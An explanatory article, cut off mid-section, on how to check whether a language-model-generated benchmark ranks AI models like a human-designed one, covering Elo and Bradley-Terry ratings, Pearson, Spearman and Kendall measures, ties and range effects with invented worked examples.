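# Checking whether a generated benchmark ranks AI models the way a human-designed one does

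## Two benchmarks, two leaderboards and the question of agreement

A benchmark is a set of test tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores with most new releases, and buyers and regulators use those scores to compare models. For years people wrote or selected the tasks, but language models can now write both the tasks and the answer keys. A benchmark made this way is called a *generated benchmark*, as opposed to a *human-designed* one.

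A generated benchmark may be full of bad questions, so its makers need to show that it works. They usually test the same models on it and on a human-designed benchmark, then check whether the rankings match. If they do, the makers conclude that both benchmarks measure the same thing. Some readers also conclude that the generated tasks are realistic. How well matching rankings support these conclusions depends on what counts as a match and what else could produce one.

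### Benchmarks, scores and leaderboards

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, use "benchmark" to mean a dataset paired with a scoring metric. By this definition, the same thousand questions form two benchmarks if answers are graded by exact match to a key in one and by a second model that reads free-form replies in the other, and the two may rank models differently.

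Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvalBuilder*, put the same idea in symbols. A benchmark is a set of N tasks plus a verifier, a piece of code that takes a model's answer to a task and returns a mark v between 0 and 1. The model's score is the average mark:

score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks, earns half marks on 10 and fails the rest scores 0.65. The verifier may compare the answer with a key, run a program that tests the model's code, or pass the answer to a rater. A rater is a person or model that grades answers or chooses between them, and researchers call a model rater a judge.

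A leaderboard lists models in order of their scores. Some leaderboards instead use Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each model has a rating, and the gap between two ratings gives the probability that one model beats the other, as in the formula that *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to head-to-head comparisons. Only the gaps matter, so adding 100 points to every model's rating doesn't change the predictions.

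### How a language model makes a benchmark

The process starts from source documents or from a description of a domain. *YourBench* (2025), an open-source program, starts from documents. It converts a user's files to a common text format, splits them into passages and summarises the whole. Several language models then receive a passage and the summary, and write questions, answers and the exact quotations that support each answer. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extracts a "domain card", an outline of a subject's topics and terms, from an existing benchmark. It then asks models to write questions that fill quotas for topic, difficulty and format. Both methods filter the results. *YourBench* drops questions whose quotations do not closely match the passage, and keeps one question from each cluster of near-duplicates. *BenchBench* discards items that are ambiguous or have a wrong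 answer key. Finally, a panel of models, usually ten in *BenchBench*, answers the remaining questions, and the scores make a leaderboard.

The instructions to the model that writes the questions matter a great deal. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) give the model a passage and ask for a question, a short answer and an explanation of why the answer is correct. An expert must be able to answer the question without seeing the passage. The model must not use phrases like "according to the document" or give the answer away in the question.

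Tasks for agents, which are models that work through many steps with files and software tools, take more work to build. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates scientific tasks of this kind. For each task, the system has to produce data files and a verified answer as well as a question. Solver models then attempt the task several times, and a judge reads the records of the attempts to decide whether the task has a well-defined answer and how often the solvers find it. If the task is too easy, or if a solver can get the answer from a single tool without the intended analysis, the system rewrites the task and tries again.

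Feedback of this sort improves tasks, but it also makes the test depend on the models being tested. Zhu and colleagues take this furthest. Their generating agent sees how some models scored on an expensive reference benchmark, then revises its own tasks and verifier so that its benchmark ranks those models more as the reference does. Agreement on those models is then weak evidence, since the agent was aiming for it. Zhu and colleagues therefore set aside other models, called *held-out models*, and test them only once the benchmark is finished. Agreement on these is much harder to produce by adjusting the benchmark.

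### Why people generate benchmarks

One reason to generate benchmarks is to save labour and money. Makers of the coding benchmark FrontierCode reported that each task took software maintainers more than 40 hours. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reports about 1.8 hours of machine work per finished generated task, including the time spent on rejected candidates. The comparison is uneven because it sets human hours against machine hours and omits the labour of designing the pipeline, but the difference is large. Rejected candidates can account for most of the cost of generating a benchmark. In *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents can reason about what others know, generating a candidate task cost $0.74, but each usable task cost $9.70 because the pipeline made roughly thirteen attempts for each one it kept.

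Expert labour makes a human-designed benchmark far more expensive. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) roughly estimates the cost of reviewing tasks for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. With 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews per task and 109 minutes per review, the reviewing takes about 12,000 hours and costs about $566,000 at ordinary wages. The 109 minutes is a proxy, based on how long people took to review a model's output rather than a draft task. The true cost is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out writing the tasks.

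Running a benchmark can also be slow and expensive. Zhu and colleagues cite agent tasks that take half a day or a full day each, and single evaluations that cost tens of thousands of dollars. Their generated benchmarks are meant as cheap substitutes for existing tests.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near the highest level yet reached and too close together to be reliably told apart. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the statistical uncertainty in that gap, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 well-known benchmarks. Saturation can happen fast. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models went from solving 23.3% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark,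 to 80.3% in eight months. A generator can produce harder tasks as soon as the old ones stop separating models.

Test items can also leak into the public text that models learn from, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark that draws its 500 problems from public software projects. Every leading model in the audit could reproduce, for at least some problems, the original programmer's fix or specific wording from the problem statement. OpenAI likened this to showing students the exam in advance. Secrecy helps against contamination, but it may not keep a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of the 60 they studied were private.

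A different remedy is to generate new tasks after the models have finished learning. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) describes a generated benchmark for library cataloguing designed to allow this. Its software can produce a fresh set of documents after any future model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Bommarito notes that this rules out direct overlap between the test and the training text, but that machine-written documents may still suit some models better than others.

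### Benchmark agreement testing

None of this ensures that the tasks are good. Having experts read every item would settle many doubts, but it would bring back the expense that generation was meant to avoid. Comparing leaderboards is much cheaper, because people have already done the expensive work on the older benchmark and its results are often public.

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, call the practice benchmark agreement testing. The tester picks an established benchmark as the reference, collects the scores of models tested on both benchmarks, and calculates how closely the scores or the rankings agree. A later version of the paper, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, describes this as the most common way to check whether a benchmark is valid. A cheaper version of an old benchmark should agree with it, but a benchmark for an ability that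 existing tests miss should disagree with them, and its makers may cite low agreement as evidence of success.

The same reasoning underlies the older social science idea of convergent validity, which holds that a new measure of a trait should correlate strongly with an established one. A short questionnaire for depression, for example, should give similar results to a longer one that clinicians already trust. This agreement supports the new measure only if the established one is valid. Desai and colleagues point out that few AI benchmarks, if any, have been validated this way, so the reference benchmark may itself be invalid.

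A generated benchmark can agree with a human-designed one that is itself flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it and estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others let incomplete ones pass. Before the audit, a generated benchmark that agreed perfectly with SWE-Bench Pro would have looked well validated.

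### Same order, same scores, realistic tasks

People use agreement between leaderboards to support at least three claims. The weakest is that the generated benchmark puts models in the same order as the human-designed one. A stronger claim is that it also gives them the same scores. The most ambitious is that its tasks are realistic, meaning they resemble the work they are meant to represent in content, setting and difficulty.

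Zhu and colleagues note that a benchmark can preserve the order of models while shifting or compressing their scores. Suppose three models score 80%, 60% and 40% on a human-designed benchmark, and 50%, 45% and 40% on a generated one. The order is the same, but a hospital that accepts only models above 75% would accept one model based on the human-designed benchmark and none based on the generated one. The gap between the best and worst models also shrinks from 40 percentage points to 10. Whether these differences matter depends on how the benchmark is used. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) requires, at minimum, that a model which ranks higher on real faces also ranks higher on synthetic ones, and treats matching the absolute accuracy as optional.

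Close scores do not guarantee the same order either. If one model scores 70.2% and its rival 70.0% on the first benchmark, and they score 70.0% and 70.3% on the second, the order flips even though neither score moves by more than 0.3 points. A tester who cares about order therefore has to compare the rankings directly, because the size of the score differences only shows how closely the scores agree. Absolute Elo ratings mean nothing on their own, so a tester who wants to compare Elo scores has to compare the gaps between models' ratings.

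Realism needs a different kind of evidence, because scores contain no information about what the tasks were. Someone has to inspect the tasks, which requires no leaderboard, or find out how the same models perform in actual work. In the evaluation of *WorkBorne* (2026), a system that generates tasks for agents, human raters scored 150 generated tasks from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including how realistic and coherent the workspace was in which a model would have to carry out the task.

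Not every benchmark needs realistic tasks, and departing from real collections in a controlled way can make a benchmark useful for choosing between models. Bommarito offers SHELF as a tool for comparing models and finding their weaknesses, and says that its scores do not estimate accuracy on a library's real catalogue. Some of its documents deliberately pair a subject with an unlikely genre, such as professional sermons about networks and biotechnology, which few libraries hold. Subject and genre tend to go together in ordinary collections, so a model could guess a document's subject from its style. The unusual pairings help testers catch models that do this.

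### Eight invented models

Suppose that eight models, M1 to M8, have taken both a human-designed benchmark and a generated one, and that each model has an Elo rating on each benchmark. The ratings are invented.

| Model | Elo, human-designed benchmark | Elo, generated benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|
| M1 | 1300 | 1290 |
| M2 | 1290 | 1280 |
| M3 | 1280 | 1300 |
| M4 | 1270 | 1310 |
| M5 | 1150 | 1140 |
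| M6 | 1050 | 1060 |
| M7 | 950 | 940 |
| M8 | 850 | 860 |

On both benchmarks, the four strongest models are rated within 30 points of one another. M5 is more than 100 points below them, followed by M6, M7 and M8 in the same order. No model's rating differs by more than 40 points between the two benchmarks. However, M1 leads on the human-designed benchmark, while the leader on the generated one is M4, which ranks fourth on the human-designed one. A company could use either leaderboard to screen out weak models and make the same choices, but its choice of the single best model would depend on which leaderboard it used. The table contains no tasks, so it can't show how realistic they are.

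## Elo ratings and agreement on the size of gaps

Elo ratings like those of the eight invented models are calculated from contests between pairs of models. Both models answer the same task, and a rater picks the better answer. If the task has a verifier, the higher mark can decide the winner. A model's rating may differ between two leaderboards because it did better on one benchmark, or because the leaderboards' makers ran the contests or calculated the ratings differently.

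### From contests to ratings

Many AI leaderboards calculate Elo ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a positive strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A competitor twice as strong as its opponent therefore wins two contests in three. Leaderboards put the strengths on a logarithmic scale, so that sᵢ = 10^(Rᵢ/400), where Rᵢ is the rating. Substituting this into the first formula and dividing top and bottom by sᵢ gives the Elo formula:

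P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

The number 400 is a convention from chess. It means that a model rated 400 points above another has odds of ten to one of beating it, or a win rate of 91%. A 100-point lead gives a win rate of 64%. On the human-designed benchmark in the invented table, M1 is 450 points above M8 and should beat it in 93% of contests.

The ratings themselves come from maximum likelihood, a method that picks the ratings under which the observed results are most probable. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, a benchmark for image-editing models, write Wᵢⱼ for the number of times i beat j and look for the ratings that maximise

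Σ Wᵢⱼ × ln P(i beats j)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of models. With two models, the answer takes one line. If A beats B in 60 contests out of 100, the odds are 60 to 40 and the gap is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points.

With three models, ratings may not be able to match every result. Suppose A and B each beat C in 60 contests out of 100, just as A beat B. Gaps of about 70 points between A and B and between B and C would put A about 141 points above C and predict a win rate of 69%, but A won only 60%, so no set of ratings matches all three results. The best compromise puts A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C, which predicts win rates of 57% for A against B and for B against C, and 63% for A against C. Under these ratings, A's expected number of wins is 57 + 63 = 120, the same as the number it won.

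The formula allows only wins and losses, so ties need a separate rule. LMSYS, the research group behind a website where people vote between two models' answers, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss in its update *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Li and colleagues do the same.

### Ratings that depend on the order of games

Chess federations use an older method that updates the ratings after every game:

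new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), E is the result the Elo formula predicted, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for joke-writing models, sets K to 32. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains each update as a small, noisy step towards the maximum-likelihood ratings.

Each update starts from the current ratings, so the order of the games matters. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, with K at 32, and play 20 games. If A wins the first ten and loses the next ten, it finishes about 130 points behind B, while the reverse order puts it about 130 points ahead. Maximum likelihood rates the two models equally in both cases, since each won ten games.

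Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a released language model usually stays the same, and the tester has all the results at once. LMSYS gave both reasons when it moved Chatbot Arena from sequential updates to Bradley-Terry in December 2023. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) adds that sequential ratings don't converge to the models' true strengths even when such strengths exist, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit does. Testers who keep the sequential method can reduce the problem by averaging over several game orders, as HumorRank does with ten shuffles.

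Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* describes a study that applied four rating methods to the same votes and checked the results against held-out votes. Bradley-Terry was accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, so a new model with few comparisons could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a method used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results. LMArena, the company that now runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboards, still uses Bradley-Terry but has added a reweighting step for models with few comparisons.

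### How many contests a small gap needs

M1 and M4 are 30 points apart on the human-designed benchmark, which means that M1 should win 54.3% of their contests. It takes many contests to tell this from a coin toss. Over n tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads has a standard error of 0.5/√n. For an excess of 4.3 percentage points to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, n must be about

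(1.96 × 0.5 / 0.043)² ≈ 520

These contests must be decisive because ties don't help separate the two models. The same calculation gives about 4,600 contests for the 10-point gap between M1 and M2.

Even 520 is a bare minimum. A model whose true win rate is 54.3% would miss the threshold about half the time, because its observed win rate will often be slightly lower. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that a tester needs 617 decisive contests for an 80% chance of detecting the better model when its win rate is 55%. They used a one-sided test, which checks for an advantage in only one direction. Their method gives about 830 contests for a win rate of 54.3%. In a large tournament, the tester may need fewer direct contests between two models, because contests against other opponents also help to estimate the gap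 between them.

Small human studies fall far short of these numbers. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models misuse long-term memories of their users, rated eight models from 150 human judgements, an average of about five for each pair of models. It used the resulting Elo ratings only to order the models, and warned against reading the gaps between ratings as reliable estimates.

### Putting two leaderboards on one scale

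Only the gaps between Elo ratings matter, so each leaderboard's makers can choose their own zero point. Kargi and Salinas (2026) centre their scale on 1500 in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 on a test of professional work. A model rated 1550 on one leaderboard and 1500 on another has therefore not necessarily done better on the first.

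There are two simple ways to align the scales. The tester can take the models that appear on both leaderboards, calculate their mean rating on each, and subtract that mean from every rating on the same leaderboard. Or the tester can choose one shared model as an anchor and shift one leaderboard until the anchor has the same rating on both. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), a software package for testing models with model judges, uses as its anchor the only model that appears in all of its collections of human votes.

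Using one model as an anchor is convenient, but any peculiarity in its results shifts every other model's rating. In the invented example, M4 rates 40 points higher on the generated benchmark than on the human-designed one. Anchoring to M4 lowers every rating on the generated leaderboard by 40 points, and a model's two ratings then differ by 35 points on average. If the tester aligns the mean ratings of the two leaderboards instead, the average difference is 15 points.

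Aligning the means can matter far more on real leaderboards. Li and colleagues list the ratings of seven image-editing models on their own scale and on LMArena's, which is based on human votes. The LMArena ratings are higher for every model, by 179 points on average. Shifting the ratings so that the means match reduces the average absolute difference to 53 points, so most of the raw difference came from where each scale sets its zero.

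The spread of the ratings is harder to align, because it depends on the tasks and on how the tester treats ties. Suppose model A wins 70% of its contests with model B, which puts it 147 Elo points ahead. The tester then adds an equal number of tasks so easy that every contest on them ends in a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, A's score falls to 60% and its lead to 70 Elo points, although neither model has changed. A judge that declares ties too readily also shrinks the gap. When Li and colleagues allowed their judge to call a tie, it did so in nearly 40% of the cases in which people saw a clear winner. They therefore made it pick a winner, asked again with the two images swapped, and recorded a tie only when the two choices conflicted.

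Opponents also affect the ratings. In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rated models against the human contestants on Codeforces, a programming contest site with four divisions. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in the second division and 948 in the fourth, which has easier problems and a different field of contestants. Chance explains some of this 1,122-point gap, since each average came from two contests and one model's ratings in a single contest differed by 1,348 points between runs. Still, a Codeforces rating means little unless the reader knows which contests it came from.

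A tester could rescale one leaderboard's ratings to match the other's spread. Unlike adding a constant to every rating, this would change the win rates that the ratings predict. Leaving the spreads as they are and reporting how much they differ is usually more informative.

### Four measures of agreement

Let xᵢ be a model's rating on the reference benchmark and yᵢ its rating on the generated one, with means x̄ and ȳ. The most common measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation:

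r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

It runs from −1 to 1, and reaches 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. That line can have any steepness, so a generated benchmark that halves every gap can still have a correlation of 1. The other measures help to detect this:

- The slope is Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². It gives the average change in the generated rating for each extra point on the reference benchmark.
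- The mean absolute error is the average size of yᵢ − xᵢ, ignoring its sign, once the two scales have been aligned.
- The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the generated ratings divided by that of the reference ratings. A value below 1 means that the generated benchmark compresses the field.

The slope equals the correlation times the spread ratio. A slope of 0.5 can therefore mean that the generated benchmark orders the models well but halves the gaps between them, or that its ratings have the right spread but correlate poorly with those from the human-designed benchmark.

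For the eight invented models, Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² is 212,950, Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² is 220,950 and Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) is 215,750. The correlation is 215,750 divided by the square root of 212,950 × 220,950, or 0.995. The table compares the results for all eight models with those for the top four alone, using ratings aligned on the mean of all eight to calculate the errors.

| Measure | All eight models | M1 to M4 only |
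|---|---:|---:|
| Pearson correlation | 0.995 | −0.80 |
| Slope | 1.01 | −0.80 |
| Mean absolute error | 15 points | 20 points |
| Spread ratio | 1.02 | 1.00 |

The first column shows almost perfect agreement even though the order of the top four models has changed so much that the correlation among those four is strongly negative. The overall correlation stays high because M7 and M8 are so far below the average on both benchmarks that they contribute 57% of the sum of products, while reshuffling four models within 40 points of one another barely affects it. Adding a few very weak models to a comparison is an easy way to raise its correlation.

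The mean absolute error is useful only when compared with the gaps that matter to the reader. An error of 15 points is small compared with the 100 points or more between M5 and M6, but larger than the 10 points between M1 and M2. The reversal at the top may also matter less than it seems. M1 should beat M4 in 54% of contests on the human-designed benchmark and in 47% on the generated one, so a company that picked the wrong one of the two would lose little.

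Based on the ratings that Li and colleagues list for the seven image-editing models, the correlation with LMArena is 0.86, but the spread ratio is only 0.57 and the slope is 0.49. A 100-point lead on LMArena corresponds on average to a lead of about 49 points on their scale.

Ratings from model judges can instead exaggerate the gaps between models. Kargi and Salinas compared ratings from eight judge models with ratings from human votes, for 55 models on LMArena. The judges ranked the models in a similar order to the human votes, with Spearman rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.98. But they rated strong models too high and weak ones too low, and the mean absolute error averaged 45.9 points across judges.

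Kargi and Salinas attribute the stretching to how testers record wins. Their judges score each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, but the usual method counts a narrow win of 9 to 8 the same as a clear win of 8 to 2. People and judges agreed on the winner in only 53% of the closest contests, compared with 85% of the most lopsided ones. Kargi and Salinas therefore replaced each win with a probability based on the difference in scores. With the setting they fitted for one judge, Qwen3-32B, a one-point lead counts as 62% of a win and a six-point lead as 95%. The average error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 points, while no judge's Spearman correlation moved by more than 0.012. The old ratings already put the models in nearly the right order, so a rank correlation alone would not have shown that the gaps were wrong.

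### How the rating method changes agreement

Testers who compare a generated benchmark with a human-designed one often change the rating method as well as the tasks, for example by comparing Elo ratings from a judge with accuracy scores. In *Correct Looks Better*, an ICML paper, Remeli and Hardt (2026) kept the questions the same and changed only the rating method. They used five benchmarks with known answers, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). A judge without the answer key compared pairs of models' answers, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry method to compute a ranking from the judge's choices.

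On four of the benchmarks, this ranking had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy, and only 6% to 9% of model pairs changed order. On SimpleQA, where the judge could answer just 4.9% of the questions correctly, 20% of pairs changed order. When the same judge graded each answer separately as right or wrong, 38% of pairs changed order, so comparing answers is apparently easier for a weak judge than grading them.

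Remeli and Hardt removed models whose accuracies were within one percentage point of each other, which made agreement somewhat easier to reach, but the effect seems to have been small. When they put such models back for GSM8K, the Kendall correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

They also applied four rating methods to the same comparisons. The average Kendall correlation with the accuracy rankings was 0.79 for Bradley-Terry, 0.77 for both the plain win rate and TrueSkill, a method from video games, and 0.72 for sequential Elo. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, TrueSkill and sequential Elo both did better than Bradley-Terry. A difference of a few hundredths between two generated benchmarks could therefore come from the rating method alone.

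The choice of opponents can matter more. Comparing every pair of models requires a lot of judgements, so many benchmarks compare each model only with one fixed opponent, called an anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried each of 22 models as the anchor on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 750 user requests. Comparing all pairs took 173,250 judgements, while using one anchor took about 16,500. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the anchor-based rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.90 with the all-pairs ranking but only 0.48 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking.

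The low second figure is weak evidence against anchors, because the all-pairs ranking had a correlation of only 0.495 with the human one. Most of the disagreement must come from the judge, the requests or the voters. The choice of anchor still matters: using the strongest model, o3, lowered the correlation with the human ranking to 0.32, the worst result, while the best anchor reached 0.58. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, and those contests gave no information about which of its opponents was better. A middling model makes a better anchor because it beats some opponents and loses to others.

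The largest reported effect of the method comes from Li and colleagues, who compared two ways of scoring image-editing models on the same prompts. The Spearman correlation with LMArena's human ranking was 0.36 when a judge scored each image separately and 0.86 with Elo ratings from paired comparisons. The comparison covers only the seven models discussed above, and the judge also changed, from GPT-4.1 to the smaller Qwen3-VL 8B. Li and colleagues also took most of the separate scores from other papers.

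Part of the improvement probably comes from pairing. On another image-editing test, Qwen3-VL 8B's agreement with individual human choices rose from 58% to 84% when this judge compared images directly. But Remeli and Hardt, who also held the judge fixed, found little average difference between paired comparisons and separate grades for text. Their strongest judge, o3, did slightly better with separate grades. The benefit of pairing seems to depend on the judge and the task, so a tester can't assume that switching to Elo will raise agreement.

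Even a carefully designed pairwise method can produce rating errors larger than the gaps between the top models on a leaderboard. Lushtaku and colleagues replaced human votes with a model judge's verdicts in 2,000 contests among 20 models on LMArena, using probabilities instead of plain wins. The resulting ratings differed from the human-based ones by an average of 54 points. If people rate two models as equal, a 54-point error in the gap between them would predict a 58% win rate for one of them. Errors of this size could easily put the top four models in the invented table in any order.

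## Rank agreement over the whole leaderboard

Testers can compare only the order of the models, which avoids having to match two rating scales. This works even when one leaderboard uses Elo ratings and the other uses percentages. But a one-point lead then counts as much as a 400-point lead.

### Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of ratings. If no models tie, a shorter formula gives the same result:

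ρ = 1 − 6 × Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and dᵢ is the difference between model i's ranks on the two leaderboards.

Kendall's tau is based on pairs of models. A pair is concordant if the same model is ahead on both leaderboards, and discordant if a different model is ahead on each. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

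Both measures equal 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed ones, and they average 0 for random orders.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that have the same order on both leaderboards. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which uses the name "decision accuracy", derives its relation to Kendall's tau. Without ties, every pair that isn't concordant is discordant, so

τ = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1

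The two measures carry the same information, but pairwise accuracy is easier to read. An accuracy of 80%, equivalent to a tau of 0.6, means that four in five pairs of models have the same order in both rankings.

For the eight invented models, only the top four change rank:

| Model | Rank, human-designed benchmark | Rank, generated benchmark | d² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| M1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| M2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
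| M3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| M4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| M5 to M8 | 5 to 8 | 5 to 8 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/504 = 0.79. Five of the 28 model pairs have opposite orders on the two benchmarks: M1–M3, M1–M4, M2–M3, M2–M4 and M3–M4. That gives τ = (23 − 5)/28 = 0.64 and a pairwise accuracy of 82%. Both coefficients are well below the Pearson correlation of 0.995, because ranks don't reflect how far M7 and M8 trail the rest.

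Rho and tau respond to different kinds of error. If the leaderboards differ only in that neighbours swap places (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), four of the 28 pairs reverse, so tau is 0.71 and rho is 0.90. If instead the top model drops to fifth and the others keep their order, four pairs again reverse and tau is still 0.71, but rho falls to 0.76, because squaring the differences in rank penalises one large move more than several small ones. Rho is therefore the better warning that a benchmark has badly misplaced one model, while tau shows how many pairs of models the two leaderboards order differently.

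### Ties

Models often tie on small benchmarks. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of 11 models on 15 benchmarks. On AIME 2024, a short mathematics competition, two of the models scored zero and three scored 16.7%. Those three scored 6.8%, 49.4% and 52.2% on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems.

For Spearman's rho, testers give tied models the average of the ranks they occupy, then calculate the Pearson correlation of the ranks, since the short formula no longer works. Kendall's tau has several versions. The formula above, known as tau-a, counts a tied pair as neither concordant nor discordant, so it can't reach 1 if there are any ties. Tau-b corrects for this:

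τ_b = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂))

P is the number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied on each leaderboard. Pairwise accuracy can also account for ties by counting a pair as correct if it ties on both leaderboards.

These choices can affect which of two generated benchmarks looks better. Suppose a second generated benchmark gives M1 to M4 identical ratings and ranks the other models as the original does. The table compares the two. The last column shows the results if M1 to M4 also tie on the human-designed benchmark, as they would if the tester treated gaps of 30 points or less as ties.

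| Measure | Original generated benchmark | M1 to M4 tie on the generated benchmark | M1 to M4 tie on both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spearman's rho | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy, counting ties | 82% | 79% | 100% |

The benchmark that can't separate the top four models scores much better on tau-b than the one that puts them in the wrong order. It scores slightly worse on pairwise accuracy because that metric counts a tie as an error when the human-designed benchmark has a clear leader.

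*Ties Matter* (2023) argues for counting ties in pairwise accuracy. In its example, one metric gets 1 of 15 pairs wrong and another gets 6 wrong, but common versions of tau rate the first metric about the same as the second or lower, because they give no credit for correct ties. Testers can also manipulate tau by rounding scores into coarse buckets, which raised one metric's correlation by a large margin, although part of the data then dropped out of the calculation. A reported tau is hard to interpret unless the tester states which version it is and how many pairs tied.

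### Why a wide range of models raises agreement

In the invented example, 22 of the 28 pairs include at least one of M5 to M8, and both leaderboards agree on all 22. Among the top four models, only M1 and M2 keep their order, so rho for those four is −0.80 and tau is −0.67. Adding eight more weak models, all below M8 and in the same order on both leaderboards, would hide this disagreement by raising tau for the whole leaderboard to 0.92 and rho to 0.97. Statisticians use the term "restriction of range" for the opposite effect, in which a correlation falls because the sample covers a narrow range.

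In a real example, from the scores that Qian and colleagues list for 11 models, the ranking on ARC, a set of science questions, has a tau of 0.82 with the ranking on DROP, a test of reading comprehension. (Their table of correlations gives 0.74.) Five pairs of models change order between the two rankings. All five pairs are among the top five models on ARC, whose scores range only from 93.2% to 95.0%, and tau for those five models is zero.

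The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied a public leaderboard of 4,576 models. Across all of them, the Spearman correlation between MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, was about 0.5. It was −0.64 in a subset of 188 mostly well-known models and −0.68 among the 111 with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

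Model size explains some of this, since larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks. But after Sha and Zhao adjusted for size, the correlation was still 0.32 on the full leaderboard and −0.63 in the subset, so the way the 188 models were trained or selected must also matter. A narrower range also doesn't always eliminate agreement. Two other benchmarks on the same leaderboard, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven groups of models that Sha and Zhao checked.

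A tester can find out where two rankings agree by grouping pairs of models by the gap between their scores. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, did this for small samples of questions from larger benchmarks, calculating pairwise accuracy for each group of pairs with a similar difference in accuracy on the full benchmark. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, no method of choosing questions correctly ordered models two percentage points apart more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, many methods exceeded 90%.

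Yauney and colleagues summarise each small benchmark by the smallest gap between two models at which it ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 25 questions, 51% of the pairs in a group of similarly sized models were closer than that. The same method works for a generated benchmark. In the invented example, the two leaderboards agree on one of the six pairs that are within 30 points on the human-designed benchmark, and on all 22 pairs that are at least 100 points apart.

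Some disagreement about close pairs is unavoidable, even between two benchmarks built in the same way. If each independently puts a pair in the correct order with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.95 this is 90.5%, but for p = 0.6 it is 52%, barely better than chance. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, derives the expected tau between two independent benchmarks of equal size. As both benchmarks grow, their disagreement shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends only on the pair of models hardest to tell apart.

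### How the tester's choices change the result

Perlitz and colleagues used more than 40 benchmarks to measure how much the result of an agreement test depends on how the tester runs it.

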